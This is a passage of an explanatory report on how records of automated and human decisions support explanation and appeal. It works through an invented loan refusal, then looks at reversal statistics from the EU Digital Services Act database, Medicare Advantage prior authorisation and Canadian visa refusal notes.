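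For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens in practice, because it often differs from the manual. If the lender's manual requires loan officers to open every credit report before confirming a refusal, the log should show whether this officer opened it.

A lender also has to plan for evidence that other companies hold. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party had supplied the system and its intellectual property was protected. They recommend contracts that let an organisation audit its suppliers or that require suppliers to provide information.

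Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping records that are relevant to their likely users, accurate, proportionate to the need and comprehensible, rather than recording everything. This advice is sensible but leaves each organisation with a lot to decide. The researchers did not build a system or test whether reviewers find more errors with these records than without them.

### Entities, activities and agents

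The *provenance* of a decision is the history of how it came about. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed tracing this history through every organisation involved. The record would cover the data that led to a decision and the effects that followed from it. The stray missed payment, for example, might have gone from a car finance company to a credit bureau and then to Carter's lender, whose own logs would cover only the last step.

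Organisations need a common format to connect their records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one as *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a score.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

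Standard relations link an activity to the entities it uses or generates, an entity to an earlier one it derives from, and an agent to another agent on whose behalf it acts.

An entity needs to be fixed because a credit file keeps changing. "The credit report that the lender received at 10:03 on 3 March" would be a better entry in the record than "Carter's credit file".

W3C also distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a scoring program may read a missed payment that has no effect on the score. The standard doesn't specify how to tell whether one thing derives from another, so whoever designs the record has to decide.

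### Carter's record

In this format, the record of Carter's refusal might contain the following entries, all of them invented.

| Entry | Type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Entity | Joan Carter, born 14 May 1986; arrived 3 March 2026 at 10:02 |
| First missed payment | Entity | Card payment due 1 August 2025; source: Northgate Bank; account holder born 14 May 1986 |
| Second missed payment | Entity | Car loan payment due 1 November 2025; source: Harbour Motor Finance; account holder born 2 November 1961 |
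| Credit report | Entity | Derives from both missed payments, which the credit bureau matched to Carter by name |
| Scoring | Activity | Model version 4.2 used the application and the credit report at 10:03 |
| Estimate | Entity | 0.58, from the scoring |
| Threshold | Entity | 0.60; the lender's credit committee set it on 12 January 2026 |
| Comparison | Activity | The lender's software compared the estimate with the threshold and proposed a refusal |
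| Human action | Activity | Loan officer 212 confirmed the refusal at 10:41 without opening the credit report |
| Notice | Entity | "Insufficient credit history", which the letter software picked from a list |

The dates of birth show the error, because the second account belongs to someone more than 24 years older than Carter. The record also shows that the only person involved never looked at the credit report, and that nothing connects the reason on the notice to the estimate.

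The lender can record the second date of birth only if Harbour Motor Finance reported it and the bureau passed it on. If the bureau sends only names and amounts, the lender could log everything it receives and still have a record in which both missed payments look like Carter's.

### Turning the record into a letter

Carter would not want to read this table, and the lender would not want to send it. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) built software that turns such records into short explanations, which they describe in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. Setting it up takes four main steps:

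1. An expert, such as a lawyer, lists the explanations that the organisation has to give and writes an example of each.
2. An engineer designs templates for the provenance record, with blanks that the decision system's logs fill in.
3. The engineer writes queries that start from the decision and follow the links back to the data each explanation needs.
4. The engineer turns each example into a sentence plan, with fixed wording and slots for the results of the query.

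Huynh and colleagues chose fixed plans over a language model because explanations that the law requires must be precise and must not mislead anyone.

In the main example, a bank has refused someone a credit card. The query collects every credit record that the decision derives from, and the software generates a sentence for the applicant that lists a salary and a late payment as factors in the credit score. Each item has an identifier that can link to its record, so the explanation is a form of evidence surfacing.

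With suitable queries and plans, the same method could generate this text from Carter's record:

> We refused your application because our model estimated your chance of repaying at 0.58 and we require 0.60. The model used your credit report, which lists a missed payment to Northgate Bank, due on 1 August 2025, and another to Harbour Motor Finance, due on 1 November 2025.

Carter has never borrowed from Harbour Motor Finance, so she would spot the mistake as soon as she read the letter. She could ask the lender to check the date of birth on that account, correct the report and rerun version 4.2 of the model. The lender can rerun it only if it has kept the old model as well as the version number.

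The letter leaves out the dates of birth because one of them is a stranger's personal data. A version for loan officers could include both dates. The lender's software could also compare the dates before anyone refused Carter, which would be better than sending her a good letter afterwards.

 

The letter states only that the model used the credit report, whereas Huynh and colleagues' sentence tells the applicant that particular records affected the score. The claim about particular records depends on an engineer's earlier decision to treat the score as derived from every credit record, because their software doesn't examine the inside of the model. If the model gave late payments no weight, the software would still generate the same sentence.

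A detailed record doesn't guarantee a specific explanation. One of the example texts is generic, telling applicants only that an automated scoring system considered their application and a credit score from an agency.

Huynh and colleagues estimate that each sentence took an engineer about two hours in a second scenario, about school places. The credit card sentences took 6.5 hours each, partly because the team was still building the software. These estimates leave out the work of connecting the software to a real decision system, which could be considerable for a bank with old computers. The decisions were simulated and the data fictitious. Eight people from a credit agency and four from a school admissions team were very positive about the explanations, but they were not people who would have to contest a refusal.

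### What a single record must preserve

Brandes asks what a single record of a decision must contain so that a reader who wasn't there can explain the outcome, see how far anyone may rely on it, work through the decision again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The answers for Carter are again invented.

| Question | Answer for Carter |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert or ask for? | Carter asked the lender to approve a loan |
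| Why was the answer not already settled? | Nobody knew whether she would repay |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her application and credit report |
| Who or what decided? | Model 4.2 and loan officer 212 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Refuse below 0.60; her estimate was 0.58 |
| What was the outcome, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this application only |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That she would have defaulted |
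| What must stay true for it to hold? | Both missed payments are hers |
| Can someone work through it again? | Yes, with the stored report and model |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The lender's complaints team, if any fact is wrong |

The eighth answer would help Carter most because it identifies the false assumption. An ordinary log would probably not contain it, since the lender's software has no separate step for assuming that both payments are hers.

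Brandes also tested how much of this a computer can check, using three invented records and 164 copies of them, each with one defect. A basic format check rejected the 51 copies with a missing section and accepted the other 113, including those with empty answers. Brandes had designed three further checks to catch the remaining defects, and they caught all of them.

Two other flawed records passed every check. In one, Brandes had rewritten a split vote as unanimous. A reader would need another record, written by someone other than the decision-maker, to find this. The other record truthfully described a wrong decision, in which a system had applied a rule to a case that the rule did not cover. A careful reader could find that mistake by applying the rule to the evidence listed.

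Real records can have every required field filled in and still contain almost no information. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict posts or accounts, and Brandes examined 25 published statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. That count is rough, because a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked them, and a stricter reading gives 24. One platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted entering the date of its decision as the date of the content, because it didn't know the real date and needed to upload the statement.

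### Staff who change the record

People may also write records differently when they expect someone to inspect them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, *Accountability Capture* (2025). Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. These accounts show that falsification happens, but not how often.

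Carter's lender might start disciplining loan officers who confirm refusals without opening the credit report. Some officers would read the reports more carefully, while others might open each one for only a second. If Carter's officer did this, the log would show that the officer had opened the report, although nobody had reviewed it.

Automatic timestamps are harder for an officer to fake than typed notes, but the lender still controls the software that produces them. Records kept outside the lender offer some protection. For example, the credit bureau could keep its own copy of the report it sent, and an auditor could compare it with the lender's copy.

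### An appeals system for online sellers

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that has handled real appeals by sellers against restrictions imposed by an online marketplace. After a first reviewer rejects an appeal, a second re-examines it and may overturn the rejection. The second reviewer often reaches a different answer because of extra checks, such as contacting a supplier, rather than better reasoning about the same evidence.

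The system represents each review as a chain from evidence to checks, findings and a decision. Every finding must come from a check, and every check must cite evidence. If the second reviewer's finding conflicts with the first reviewer's, the system links the two. For a new appeal, it looks up similar cases and identifies the checks that resolved them. If the evidence for an essential check is missing, it requests that evidence instead of guessing.

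In one case, a customer received food that was three months out of date. Over 107 days, the seller supplied purchase orders and stock records, and reviewers checked the inventory, the warehouse and the supplier. They found one defect in 4,523 transactions, treated it as an isolated incident and granted the appeal. A reader can trace each finding to the check behind it. In Carter's case, the missing check would be a comparison of dates of birth.

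In a test on past cases, the system agreed with the second reviewer 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a language model alone. The language model's agreement rose to 87.5% when it had to base its checks on evidence and could ask for more. These percentages correspond to 23, 17 and 21 cases out of 24, so the test was probably very small.

The system then agreed with human reviewers in 132 of its first 136 live cases, or 97.1%, although the abstract gives 96.3%. It never recommended approving an appeal that the reviewers rejected. These are good results, but they measure agreement with reviewers who may have been wrong.

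### More checks and more reversals

Du and colleagues also counted the investigative actions in 27 test cases. The 19 cases in which reviewers overturned the first decision averaged 4.89 actions, compared with 2.00 in the other eight. Du and colleagues conclude that successful appeals require deeper investigation, and suggest that it causes the reversals.

The numbers don't show that the extra checks caused the reversal, because a strong case could produce both. A seller with genuine invoices and a helpful supplier gives the reviewer more to check and is also more likely to deserve to win. If a seller sends only an apology, the reviewer may have nothing to investigate, and more effort would not change the result.

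Deciding to overturn a rejection could also lead a reviewer to write a longer record. A reviewer who overrules a colleague has good reason to write down every check, whereas one failed check may be enough to uphold a rejection. The system extracts actions from these written records, so it would miss any that a reviewer took but didn't mention.

The comparison group also includes cases that ended in a request for more information. Some essential checks had not taken place in these cases because evidence was missing, which accounts for part of the group's low fact count. The group is also very small. If 19 of the 27 cases were reversals, only eight remain, but the number of facts in eight cases cannot average the reported 11.67.

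The marketplace could test whether investigation causes reversals by randomly selecting some rejected appeals for extra checks and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest.

### What records cost, and what they leave out

A detailed record contains sensitive information about the decision subject and sometimes about other people, such as Carter's namesake, who never applied to this lender. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could do harm if they leaked and might interest law enforcement or surveillance programmes. They recommend encryption, limits on access, and a log of who has viewed the data.

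Recording everything also takes a huge amount of storage and can make the important part hard to find. An organisation might even hide it this way on purpose. If the lender answered Carter's complaint with 400 pages of logs, she could miss the second date of birth on page 312. A provenance query would pick out the few entries she needs, but the lender writes the query and so decides what she sees.

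Trade secrets are a limited obstacle to Carter's request, because her record contains the model version and the estimate but not how the model calculates anything. Records from the model-building stage are more sensitive, since they may include the features and weights. The lender could show those records to a regulator or court in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice has required when a company claims a trade secret.

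Even a complete log would not explain why the model treats missed payments as it does. Carter's record shows only that the model received two missed payments and returned 0.58. Huynh and colleagues suggest adding the results of methods such as SHAP, and the lender could also rerun the model without the second payment to see how much the estimate changes. Neither would show whether the model is right to give missed payments that much weight. Carter doesn't need to know this, because she only has to show that the payment isn't hers. The log would be much less help to an applicant whose file is accurate but who thinks the model judges one missed payment too harshly.

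## Notices and appeals in systems already in use

Online platforms in the EU and private Medicare insurers in the United States must report how often they reverse decisions on appeal. Canada's immigration department recently began sending refused applicants its officers' notes. These records concern real people with something to lose, but they rarely show whether the original decision was right.

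### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose that Joan Carter's lender refuses 1,000 people in a year. Of these, 100 appeal, and the lender reverses 80 of the refusals. The 80% reversal rate doesn't show that most of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, because it covers only the ones that were appealed.

But nobody has looked again at the other 900. If all of them would have failed on appeal, the lender would have reversed 80 refusals in 1,000, or 8%. If all of them would have succeeded, it would have reversed 980, or 98%. More generally, let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed:

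ar ≤ share reversed if everyone appealed ≤ ar + (1 − a)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. If 900 people had appealed and 720 had won, the reversal rate would still be 80%, but the range would be only 72% to 82%.

Carter has a strong case but may never appeal, because her notice gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. The lender therefore can't assume that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and that the true share of wrong refusals is below 80%. It could estimate that share by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If it reviewed 200 and reversed 20, its best estimate for all 1,000 refusals would be about 17%.

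The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether the first decision was right. An applicant might win by sending rent receipts that the lender had never seen, even though the refusal was reasonable based on the original file. If the original file was inaccurate, a second reviewer who reads it will probably reach the same wrong answer.

### Billions of statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their posts or accounts. Each of these *statements of reasons* must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law gives no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide for themselves how specific to be.

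Platforms must also submit their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to Brandes.

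The best evidence on what platforms write is older. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. They looked especially at the compulsory field where platforms give the facts behind each decision in up to 5,000 characters.

| Platform | Share of all statements | What it usually entered as the facts | Fully automated decisions |
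|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 52.2% | One paragraph listing things it may consider, such as product data and website quality (99.5% of its statements) | Most or all |
| TikTok | 17.1% | One sentence stating that it had investigated on its own initiative (98.5%) | Most or all |
| Facebook | 9.8% | One of two sentences, stating that the content or the account broke the terms of use | Some |
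| Instagram | 0.7% | The same two sentences | Some |
| AliExpress | 0.5% | Details of the product, for example that the seller had selected the wrong brand name | Most or all |

The entries from Google Shopping, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are generic explanations, because millions of people with different posts and products received the same wording. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that a user could base a good appeal on these explanations.

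Automation doesn't seem to make reasons generic. AliExpress automated most of its decisions and gave the most specific reasons, although it wrote most of them in Chinese. X reported no automated decisions, and its entries were only about 59 characters long. A program that has detected a wrong brand name can easily include that detail in a notice, while a busy human moderator may prefer a stock phrase.

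The share of automated decisions also depends heavily on which platforms report most. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of 439 million statements from eight large platforms, found that these platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. The current figure of 43% is much lower, but it covers hundreds more platforms, so it doesn't show that any platform now relies more on people.

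### How much the database can tell us about notices

Platforms can also give a reason outside the field for facts. Google Shopping used another field to name the rule a seller had broken, and in 37% of its statements this was "promotional overlay on image". A seller who reads that can check whether her picture has an advertising banner across it. In the same field, Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms of service, which would help a user much less.

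The few recent statements that Brandes examined also vary. One told a developer that their browser extension requested two named permissions it didn't use, which the developer could check in a minute. Another told a host that short-term lets could resume once the host updated some registration information. This advice about recourse is useful, but it wouldn't help a host whose registration was already correct.

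None of the 25 statements included information on where to appeal, but the public database has no field for it. The DSA requires platforms to include this information in the notice they send to the user, and neither Brandes nor Kaushal and colleagues studied those notices. A user may also be able to see the post, which the database leaves out for privacy. The notices could therefore be more useful than the public entries, although a platform that writes a stock sentence for the regulator may well send the same one to its users.

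Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the database. According to Ranucci and colleagues, *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half the platforms analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Eßer and Spanakis compared 100 TikTok statements with the company's terms of service and found that both often amounted to broad catch-all phrases.

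Ranucci and colleagues argue that the design of the database is partly to blame. Platforms have to choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the most common choice in 2026. A marketplace that removes a product it doesn't allow could choose the category for unsafe or prohibited products, but the catch-all also has a subcategory for goods that the platform doesn't permit. Either choice would be accurate, and the catch-all is safer for a company worried about choosing the wrong category.

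Ranucci and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to sort passages from 447 policy documents into the same categories. It chose the catch-all more often than any other category, in 1,330 of 6,225 assignments, although a language model has no legal risk to avoid. This is weak support, because one of the researchers labelled a sample of the passages and agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels. The overlap in the published list of categories is much better evidence, as the researchers themselves say.

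They overstate the problem when they cite Kaushal and colleagues for the claim that over 99.8% of statements use the catch-all category. That figure is the share of decisions that platforms based on their own terms rather than on the law. A reason based on a platform's terms can still be quite specific, such as "Promotional overlay on image", which is a breach of Google's terms.

### Fifty million reversals

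Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights.

These figures are little help in estimating how many decisions were wrong. At that rate, users made about 41 million appeals every six months, or roughly one for every 100 statements that the database listed in six months of 2026. The periods don't match, so this ratio is only a rough guide. If users appeal 1% of decisions and win 30% of those appeals, the share that platforms would reverse if everyone appealed could be between 0.3% and 99.3%.

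People may have good reasons not to appeal. A seller whose picture has a banner across it can upload another picture. Someone whose comment the platform removed may not think an appeal is worth ten minutes, even if the platform was plainly wrong.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It hears disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and harmful content that a platform has left up (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). The DSA doesn't let such bodies impose a binding settlement.

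In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms' own rate was 30%, but the two groups of cases are hardly comparable because the outside bodies handled very few disputes, probably from people who were unusually sure of their case.

Appeals Centre Europe complained in October 2025 that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had often stalled and refused to engage with it, according to an AFP report in Dawn. It was especially critical of YouTube. If an outside body finds for the user because a platform hasn't answered, the reversal doesn't necessarily show that the platform's decision was wrong.

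### Appeals without evidence

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Their appeal forms did not appear to let users explain why they thought a decision was wrong or provide supporting evidence.

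Even an excellent notice would be of limited use with an appeal form that doesn't accept evidence. Suppose Instagram removes a photographer's picture and tells her exactly which image it thinks she copied. She has a contract showing that she may use the image, but the form has nowhere to attach it, so she can only ask Instagram to look at the same picture again.

If the Commission was right about the forms, users could not have won reversals from Meta by attaching new evidence. Meta would have reversed its decisions using material it already had, so a reversal is closer to an admission of error than it would be in a system that accepts new documents. Some of those decisions may still have been close calls on which two moderators would disagree.

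The European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box to its appeal forms and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta's reversal rate may rise as a result, but this wouldn't mean its first decisions had become worse.

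### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. In 2024, about 33 million of its members were in *Medicare Advantage* plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. Traditional Medicare, the rest of the programme, requires this for far fewer services.

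KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses figures that insurers must send to the government. KFF, a health policy organisation, also gives figures for traditional Medicare, where the latest usable appeals data are from 2022. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
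|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 72,029 (27.6%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Share of all denials reversed | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Possible share if everyone had appealed | 9% to 98% | 2% to 95% |

The Medicare Advantage figures are very close to the invented ones for Carter's lender and leave almost the same uncertainty. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials, at least in part. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 3.6 million patients who didn't appeal would have won.

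It might be possible to estimate this by checking whether appeals succeed less often where more people make them, which would suggest that the first people to appeal have the strongest cases. There is a hint of this pattern in traditional Medicare. Patients appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%.

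But Medicare Advantage data weakly suggest the opposite. Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of denials, at 1.6%, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51.0%. Insurers and services differ in too many other ways for either comparison to be conclusive.

According to KFF, the high reversal rate may show that insurers should have approved many of these requests in the first place, but some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. For example, a doctor might forget to include a test result when requesting a scan, then send it with the appeal. The patient has still had to wait for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

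A specific reason would help whether the doctor left out a test result or the insurer overlooked it. If the insurer writes that it has no record of the test, the doctor can send the result or point out that it was on page two. If the insurer writes only that the treatment is "not medically necessary", she has to guess what would change the decision.

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to send patients a written notice with the specific reasons for a denial. Since January 2026, a newer rule has also required them to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for anything other than drugs. The doctor, who has the medical records, is often best placed to use that reason. KFF notes that the same rule cut the standard decision time from 14 days to seven and requires insurers to publish their rates of approval, denial and approval after appeal.

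The figures don't show how many denials were automated. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but insurers report the number of requests, denials and appeals to the government, not how they made each decision. They also don't report results by type of treatment, although a pilot programme is collecting more detailed data in 2026. Citing the 80.7% as an error rate for AI would be a mistake, because it may mostly concern decisions by people.

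### The notes behind a Canadian refusal

Canadian visa refusal letters usually use standard phrases, for example that the officer is not satisfied the applicant will leave Canada at the end of her stay. The officer's notes may give the reason for that conclusion, such as that her bank statements don't show where a recent deposit came from.

Applicants used to see only the first layer unless they filed a formal Access to Information request, according to Careers360. Canada's immigration department has sent officers' decision notes with most refusals of temporary residence since 29 July 2025 and of permanent residence since 26 May 2026, according to the government's *Explaining application refusals*. Exceptions include electronic travel authorisations and applications on humanitarian grounds.

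An officer makes the final decision and writes the note, so these refusals are not fully automated, even if the department uses software to sort applications first. The note is also closer to an evidence trail than the letter. An applicant who reads about the unexplained deposit can show that it came from selling a car.

The notes may not always contain this much. Two days after the change, Philipp Reichert of the University of British Columbia called the first examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level", according to BUILA's *Canada*, a copy of a news report. This is one person's reaction to a handful of notes. Officers may have written better ones since, or they may have become more guarded now that they know applicants will read them.

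The department can remove parts of a note to protect private or sensitive information, so it tells applicants who go to the Federal Court to state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have received a note. The court can then request the complete reasons and check whether anything is missing. The note may be enough to help someone decide whether to challenge a refusal, but the department does not treat it as the full record for the challenge.

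### Whether specific notices lead to more successful appeals

None of the studies or official figures on these three systems shows whether people who receive more specific notices are more likely to appeal or to win. The DSA database contains the platforms' reasons but not the result of each appeal, while the Commission and KFF count appeals without looking at the notices. Stewart's survey did compare explanations with outcomes, but mostly in lawsuits and regulators' cases.

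*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine what users did after moderators removed one of their posts. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Moderators chose when to explain a removal, so the users who got explanations may have differed from those who didn't. The communities that gave more explanations may also have been better run in other ways. But the result is plausible, since someone who learns that a forum bans advertising can stop advertising there.

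This evidence concerns recourse, which is a user's ability to get a better result next time, but doesn't show whether users can contest a wrong decision. If a moderator wrongly removes a user's post about breast cancer as sexual content and explains why, the user might never mention the subject again. She would then have fewer posts removed and count as a success, even though the moderator's mistake was never corrected.

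Researchers studying appeals would also need to choose their measure carefully, because the reversal rate doesn't show how many mistakes are corrected. If Carter's lender replaced its generic notices with specific ones, appeals might rise from 100 to 200 and reversals from 80 to 120. The reversal rate would fall from 80% to 60%, even though 40 more people had their refusals overturned. Alternatively, the only effect might be that 15 people with hopeless cases decide not to appeal. The lender would then reverse 80 of 85 appealed refusals, raising the rate to 94% without correcting any more mistakes.

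Recent changes offer some chances to measure this properly. In Canada, most people refused temporary residence began receiving notes ten months before most people refused permanent residence did. Researchers could compare how court challenges changed in the two groups over that period, and how many succeeded. The new American rule is less suitable for this, because insurers had to start giving doctors specific reasons and deciding twice as fast in the same month.
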